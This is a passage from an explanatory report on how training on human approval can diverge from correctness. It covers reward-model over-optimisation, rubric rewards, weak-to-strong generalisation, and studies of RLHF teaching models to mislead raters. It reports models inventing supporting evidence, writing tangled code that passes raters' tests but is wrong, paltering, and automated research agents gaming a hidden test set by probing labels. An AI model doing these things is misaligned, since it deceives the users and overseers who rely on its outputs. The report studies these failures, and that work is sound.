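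Stiennon and colleagues also used this method directly, by having a model write many summaries and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the model itself so that it writes good summaries more often. Both methods can use the raters' tacit knowledge, since raters don't have to explain what makes a summary good.

Selection works only if labellers can tell the candidates apart. Labellers agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate, but on only 60% of pairs from the version trained on feedback, although the second figure has a standard error of 6 points. If summaries become so similar in quality that labellers choose almost at random, the model learns little from further comparisons.

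Summarisation also suits the method because people can check the work. The posts were short, and a labeller who had read one could see whether a summary contained invented details, so their approval was strong evidence that the summary was accurate. When raters cannot check an answer, their approval is much weaker evidence, and a model may gain approval without becoming correct more often.

### What happens when the reward model is pushed too hard

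Over-optimisation means training a model against an imperfect score until the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by training several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from their starting point. Labellers liked the summaries more at first. With further training, the labellers' approval fell while the reward model's predictions of it kept rising, and eventually those predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

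A Reddit user wrote that his fridge had broken a month earlier and his landlord still hadn't repaired it. An over-optimised model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts repeated many of the same phrases, including the misspelling "postponees". They still gave the rough gist of each post, but any labeller would have recognised them as bad writing. The reward model's training data contained nothing like them, so its scores for them were extrapolations.

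Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the decline depends on the amount of optimisation. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, the method of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They called the reward model under pressure the proxy and measured true quality with a separate "gold" score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R follows these curves:

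- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. Both formulas set the gold score to zero at d = 0. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching that peak would take about 1,400 answers per question. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

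Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is inaccurate very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold score. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but the gold score still rises by an average of 2 points for every 3 gained on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

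Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Its effect was much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh labels and fitting a new reward model k times during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds βd log k to the final gold score.

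### The gold score is also a model

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its output as correct by definition. This model provided both the gold score and the labels for training the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

The curves therefore measure how far a reward model can depart from the approver it imitates, but not how far approval departs from correctness. If a proxy matched the gold model perfectly, its curve would never turn down, even if the gold model were wrong about half of the answers. Larger reward models and more labels make the proxy match the approver more closely, including any mistakes the approver makes. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it does not capture the additional over-optimisation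 that occurs when labels differ from what people actually want.

The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is better evidence that training can make a reward model's scores diverge from human approval, because real labellers judged the over-optimised summaries. But it too compares a reward model with approval rather than with quality, and the labellers' verdicts are evidence of quality only because they could check the summaries against the posts.

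Later studies have continued to use models instead of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the outcome depends on the amount of preference data. Their formula fits the results closely, but the feedback came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

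### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers want to know whether a reward model is good before they train anything against it. Benchmarks such as RewardBench test this, typically by giving the reward model two answers and checking whether it scores the better one higher. Where human preferences decide which answer is better, a high benchmark score means the reward model predicts approval well.

Predicting human preferences can be hard. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to predict which of an assistant's replies people preferred, using a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features (the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal) raised the best result to 0.84. Some of these relate to quality, but length may have helped because labellers tend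 to favour long replies whether or not they are better.

A reward model's good result on ordinary answers is also weak evidence of how it will perform under optimisation, when the summariser starts to produce unusual ones. Oprea and Bâra report a growing consensus that accuracy on pairs is not enough, and that researchers should also examine the models trained against the reward model.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do nearly the same job as automatic metrics for evaluating text. Both give a piece of text a score that should match human judgment, but the two fields rarely cite each other. To show what reward-model researchers had missed, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on a benchmark of difficult translation pairs. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the version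 that people had rated higher 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse on translations into English. When the original was Chinese, it picked the higher-rated version 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

Gehrmann argues that a metric usually measures one well-defined quality, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect the policies of the company that uses it. He therefore doubts that general benchmarks can usefully compare reward models from different companies.

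If automatic metrics and reward models are so similar, testing a model with a metric may provide little protection against the faults of the reward model that trained it. Another of Gehrmann's experiments, in which he asked language models whether articles supported their summaries, illustrates the danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. Yet both models predicted the human verdicts less well than an older model trained specifically for the task. The two may have relied on the same features of the text, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right.

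### Rubrics as rewards

Many developers now replace the overall preference with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is a prominent example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and a language model can check each answer against them.

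Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. For a question with k criteria, the simplest version of the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

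Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. The answer should tell the user to call an ambulance (essential), ask how long the pain has lasted (important), use plain language (optional) and avoid suggesting a drug without asking about allergies (pitfall). An answer that meets every criterion except the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. In the version that worked best, a judge model read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

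Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had held back:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
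| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Every rubric gave better results than the judge's score without one, but physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model derived from reference answers. Imitating the experts' answers worked worst, which fits the idea that people can specify or recognise a good answer more easily than a model can learn to write one from examples.

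The test favours the rubric methods, however, because HealthBench also scores answers with physicians' rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both applied the rubrics during training and scored the finished models. If it tends to credit answers that only appear to meet a criterion, models will learn to write such answers in training and get credit for them again in the test.

### Does a rubric escape the sceptical argument?

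A rubric removes some sources of error. Raters can agree more easily on whether an answer mentions an ambulance than on whether it is good, so their scores are less noisy. The experts also write the list before they see the model's answer, so a confident tone cannot sway them. Anyone can inspect the criteria and correct one that is wrong, which is hard to do with a preference learned by a reward model.

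Somebody still has to decide what goes in a rubric and how much each item counts. People are then approving the criteria instead of the answers, so errors that experts share end up in the rubric. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, until studies of infant deaths showed that this was dangerous. A rubric from that period would have given points for the harmful advice, and checking answers against it carefully would only have made the model give that advice more consistently.

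A fixed list can also miss things. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic rubric, the same for every question, worked poorly because it left out what mattered in each case. A rubric written for a single question has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An answer earns nothing for a useful point that the experts did not think of, and may lose nothing for a mistake that they did not foresee.

The criteria in the formula do not have to rest on opinion. Gunjal and colleagues point out that when a rubric's only criterion is a match with a known correct answer, the reward becomes ordinary marking against an answer key. A criterion can also rest on a measured result, such as the dose of a drug that worked in a clinical trial. The argument therefore does not apply to criteria that have an outside check, provided the judge applies them correctly. However, the choice of criteria and their weights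 usually still depends on approval.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using answer keys for closed problems and rubrics for open questions produced better results than using either alone. Gunjal and colleagues have some evidence that rubric training taught more than how to satisfy rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, their best science model scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall mark. The gain on HealthBench, which is also scored with rubrics, was up to 31%.

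## Strong models trained on weaker judges' labels

Goldberg could tell that his formulas had improved on the clinicians because he had diagnoses to compare them with. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained large models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, then scored the large models against the correct answers, which they had kept out of that training.

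Burns and colleagues wanted to know what will happen when people supervise models that know more than they do. They couldn't test this directly, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future model. They hoped the large model would be more accurate than the small one that taught it, and called this result weak-to-strong generalisation. The models, from the GPT-4 family, are now old, but researchers still use the design.

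### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on part of the data with the correct labels.
2. Have the teacher label the rest of the data, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The researchers then test all three models on new items and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

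PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5, meaning the student has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a student at 79% with a teacher at 78% and a ceiling of 80% would also score 0.5.

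If the researchers had instead scored the student against its teacher's labels, it would have lost a point for each label it corrected, just as the perfect judge of research proposals lost points for disagreeing with the consensus.

### Results on three kinds of task

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. In the chess task, a model read the moves of a game and had to give the best next move. In the third task, reward modelling for ChatGPT, a model predicted which of two replies a person preferred.

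| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of intermediate models: clear gains, especially for large students |
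| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies' text: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but they usually fell well short of the ceiling. In chess, larger students trained by the same teacher recovered a smaller share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Some large models trained by very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than they did with no puzzle training. They had seen many chess games in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and the poor labels apparently made them use that knowledge less well.

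The chain of intermediate models avoids large jumps in model size. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping, in a narrower sense than the one used so far in this report. The method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. They hoped this would make the differences between good and bad replies more prominent in the model's internal representations. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student help that a weak teacher could not give.

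### "Correct" labels that were human preferences

The best move in a chess puzzle does not depend on anyone's opinion, but in the reward-modelling task the labels that counted as correct were human preferences. A PGR of 10% there means that the student closed a tenth of the gap in predicting approval. Even a PGR of 100% would show only that the student predicted approval as well as a large model trained directly on human preferences, not that it was right where people were wrong. Some of the language tasks have the same limitation, including one that asks whether somebody's excuse for not doing something is valid.

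Burns and colleagues leave open why plain training worked so much worse on this task than on the language tasks. Random noise in the test labels would not explain it, because if raters' answers flip at random on some fraction of pairs, the measured differences between teacher, student and ceiling all shrink by the same factor and the PGR stays the same. Noise in the training labels could still contribute to the difference.

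Jan Leike, one of the researchers, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reward modelling was the task he really cared about. He said the language results alone would have made the method look much more promising, but on reward modelling larger students barely improved on their teachers. If people become weak supervisors like those teachers, RLHF may leave much of a strong model's ability unused. The 2023 paper concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. In the conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) changed "will likely" to "may".

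### Letting the student disagree

Plain training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label, even if the student is right. The confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own answer rounded to a definite yes or no:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, t) + α · CE(f, s)

f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, t is the teacher's probability, and s is the student's rounded answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when f equals the target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts relative to the teacher's. The formula is equivalent to training on the single target (1 − α)t + αs.

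Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the teacher what the task is.

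The method also uses the proportion of yes answers, which may not be known in real tasks. The researchers had balanced the datasets so that about half the answers were yes, and they set the rounding cutoff so that half of the student's answers in each batch became yes. They report that this mattered in only a few settings.

The confidence loss helps if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher. This was true of large students with small teachers on most of the language tasks. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss, and on some datasets it lowered accuracy. The formula treats confident corrections and confident mistakes the same way, so the researchers needed the correct answers to find out which they had encouraged.

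### When students copy mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fitted the teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. In practice, training is short, and a student often learns the task before it learns the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

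A student that was always right would agree with the teacher as often as the teacher was right. With plain training, students often agreed with the teacher noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them, though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced the copying further, and in a few cases the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on.

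Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake the teacher made while keeping its accuracy the same. In one test on science questions, both teacher and student were simple classifiers that used features from a language model. The teacher could use only some of the features, so the student, which had all of them, could reproduce the teacher's answers, and it barely improved on them. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

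In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's verdict to the question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." The student could match the teacher's labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

These results complicate the distinction between rater noise and systematic rater error. A small model can make the same mistake every time, so averaging many of its answers would not help. But if the large model trained on those answers cannot easily learn the pattern behind the mistake, the mistake affects it much as noise would, and it still learns from the other answers. The large model can therefore correct some of the small model's systematic errors, and is most likely to repeat those whose pattern it can learn.

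### How disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for models that predict numbers. Let d(A, B) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Under their assumptions,

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount that student and teacher disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

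The proof is geometric and treats each possible set of predictions as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the teacher. The theorem assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. The angle at the student's position between the lines to the teacher and to the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. Otherwise, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the truth, but it is already at the closest reachable point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

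An invented example shows why the type of error matters. Item 2 is twice as large as item 1, and the student has learned in pretraining that value is proportional to size. The student needs the teacher's labels only to learn the value per unit of size.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher A | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Student of A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher B | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
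| Student of B | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |

The teachers are equally inaccurate. Teacher A's mistakes do not fit any proportional rule, so the student cannot reproduce them, and the proportional rule closest to A's labels happens to be the true one. Teacher B overrates everything by half, which is itself a proportional rule, so the student copies the error exactly.

Disagreement therefore signals improvement only if the student's assumptions are right. If the true values had been 4 and 3, teacher A would have had no error and its student would have had an error of 2.5, with the same disagreement as before. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their weak and strong models, the student's disagreement with its teacher matched the accuracy it had lost. We can measure a model's disagreement with its approvers without an answer key, but we cannot tell from this whether the model has improved.

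In their main simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. They also tested models that predicted properties of molecules, with eight teachers of different sizes. On one dataset, subtracting the disagreement from the teacher's error identified the most accurate student, though every student's true error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than this figure. The theorem allows for such a gap when the student can't quite represent the truth. Choosing a student this way also requires some correct answers, to measure the teacher's true error.

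The original theorem does not cover choices between categories, such as yes or no. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to those tasks in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, with an extra error term when the reachable region is not convex. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy that depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also warns against training for too long, which fits the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

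### How people differ from a small model

Burns and colleagues name two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Their large models had never trained on the small models' answers, but had trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A future model may easily predict what a person would say, including the mistakes. Human supervision could then resemble the test in which the student could repeat the teacher's verdict.

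The other reason is that the student may already have learned the task during pretraining. Science questions like those in the tests appear on the internet with correct answers, so the teacher's labels only had to get the student to use what it had already learned. If nobody has answered a question correctly, the answer cannot be in the training data, and the student would have to work it out from other knowledge.

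The researchers tested whether the method depends on such exposure by using image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The teacher, an older image classifier, was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. A student can therefore surpass its teacher without having seen labelled examples in pretraining. But the images had visible features that separated the categories, and it is less clear what features of a research proposal would do the same.

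### Automated researchers in 2026

By 2026, AI models were themselves searching for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 propose ideas, run experiments and share their results. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had half a billion. The main task was again to predict preferences between chat replies.

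Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, searched without labels for a pattern inside the student that separated good replies from bad ones. It gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher, and then rewarded the student for keeping the same preference when the order of the two replies changed. Like the confidence loss, it used the student's knowledge to determine which of the teacher's labels to rely on.

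The student trained without the correct answers, but the agents used them indirectly when searching for a method. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so they could keep whatever agreed best with the hidden labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that relied on gaming the test. Even so, the 0.97 came from a search guided by an answer key, so it doesn't show how well a search would do on a task without one.

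Performance on other tasks is better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to checking maths answers and computer programs, changing only their settings. The better one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own initial judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

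Success with small models did not carry over to a large one. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data on which replies people found helpful, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The method uses the student's own preferences to correct the labels, and on these data those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they had asked it only for a one-word choice, without any reasoning. In August 2026, Anthropic had better results on a different problem, fixing ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. Those fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used to develop them.

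## Raters who cannot check the answer

The labellers who compared Reddit summaries could read the whole post and spot an invented detail. Raters often have a harder job, because a program may fail only on unusual inputs, or an answer about a long document may depend on a page they have no time to find. In these cases, training on approval can make a model's mistakes harder to notice without making them less common.

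### How selection favours hidden mistakes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain a visible mistake, which raters usually notice, and 10% contain a hidden mistake, which they usually miss. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 20% of those with a visible mistake and 90% of those with a hidden one. Each round of training multiplies each kind of answer's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After one round, the shares are proportional to 0.5 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.9, so about 70% of answers are correct, 14% contain a visible mistake and 16% contain a hidden one.

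| Rounds of training | Answers that are correct | Answers that raters approve | Wrong answers that raters approve | Approved answers with a hidden mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 34% | 16% |
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 77% | 82% | 87% | 24% |
| 10 | 61% | 84% | 90% | 42% |
| 20 | 32% | 87% | 90% | 70% |

For the first three rounds, training removes visible mistakes and the model improves. After that, almost no visible mistakes remain, and approval rises by another 5 points while accuracy falls by more than half. The penalised reward that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries produces the same pattern if an answer's score is the logarithm of its chance of approval. Weakening the penalty then has the same effect as adding rounds.

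The raters themselves approve the final answers, so the cause is not a faulty reward model, as it was with the over-optimised summaries.

Accuracy falls only if raters approve hidden mistakes slightly more often than correct answers. If they approved 80% of both, accuracy would level off at 83%, and if they preferred the correct answers, it would eventually approach 100%. There is some reason to expect raters to prefer hidden mistakes, because a false answer can include whatever invented evidence sounds best, while an honest one is limited to the evidence that exists. But even without that preference, the mistakes that remain after a few rounds are mostly ones that raters miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same of mistakes in AI-written research.

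### Testing raters against a hidden answer key

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models were from an earlier generation and had about 7 billion parameters, but the design is still useful because it measures approval and correctness separately.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit, so it was still human judgment, but based on much better information than the raters had. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

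The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and once with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters with a rule. Because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, the rule rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's.

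Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
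|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isn't affected by changes in which questions the model got right. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

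Carelessness doesn't explain the result. In the reading task, raters used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained. The evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

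The researchers also trained models directly on the answer key. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training did not reward these models for explaining their answers well, and raters often said they were unsure. A developer choosing between models by approval would have picked the one that had learned to win approval, even though the one trained on the answer key was right more often.

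### How the outputs changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics supported the chosen answer. Errors in the reasoning were usually subtle confusions about causes.

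The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Since raters couldn't easily find the fault by reading, they relied on writing tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout helped raters find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

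Wen and colleagues tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than chance. A similar detector had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the most serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and found that, on the reading task, neither reward model received the passage during training. The model that answered the questions received only the first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of a typical passage. GPT-4o classified about 88% of these extracts as lacking enough information to settle the question.

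Under these conditions, the reward model could not score a correct answer above a wrong one with an equally good argument, and the answering model could rarely find the correct answer anyway. Training could therefore improve only the argument. The model trained with the general reward model answered correctly about 50% of the time, the same as guessing between two options.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed this version of the experiment. They gave both models the whole story, used a newer model that could read it, asked for the reasoning before the answer, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story.

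In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to consult a long document. They add that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. The first point is reasonable, but the paper described its training as standard and mentioned neither restriction. Imitating hurried raters also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

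The reading result therefore shows what happens when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, and it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF. But the critique doesn't show that the effect disappears, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three versions and did not ask people to judge the outputs. In the invented example above, the first three rounds raise accuracy from 50% to 77%, but they also raise the share of wrong answers that raters accept from 34% to 87%. The repaired model may also have become more accurate while its wrong answers became more convincing, and only a new study with human raters could test this. The critics accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

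The objection applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Another weakness is that the experiment used two easy tests as the reward, a poor choice when 34 tests were available. This imitates cases where developers have no better reward, but it does not show how common those cases are.

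Raters also had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15, so they could only search for the relevant part. More time might have let them catch many of the mistakes, but the researchers did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, or test larger models. A more capable model would find the correct answer more often, which should increase the reward for honesty, but it could also argue more convincingly for a wrong one.

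Later evidence using a different measure is consistent with the original study. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of a model's responses receiving the top rating for user satisfaction rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). This is evidence that approval can rise while candour falls, though a response can contain any of these kinds of language and still reach the right conclusion.

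### Which mistakes raters notice

Raters can miss mistakes even when models haven't been trained to hide them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to give 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

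Refusing to answer lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered them much less. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, which are obvious at a glance. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

If people mark factual errors unreliably, the regression will underestimate how much a real error affects the score, so the low weight for factual errors doesn't necessarily mean that raters care little about facts. Either way, a model trained on the scores gains little by getting its facts right.

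The crowdworkers also found it hard to judge one quality separately from the rest. Some of the texts answered a different request from the one shown, and crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though a mismatched request cannot make a text contradict itself. Their general impression of a text seems to have influenced their marks on specific criteria. Asking raters to mark each criterion separately therefore gives less protection against this influence than it appears to.

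In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously or with authority. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Hosking and colleagues report these gaps, leaving out refusals:

| Tone of the answer | Shortfall in factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Shortfall in misrepresentations of the request |
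|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Normal | 16.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Assertive | 22.3 points | 16.9 points |

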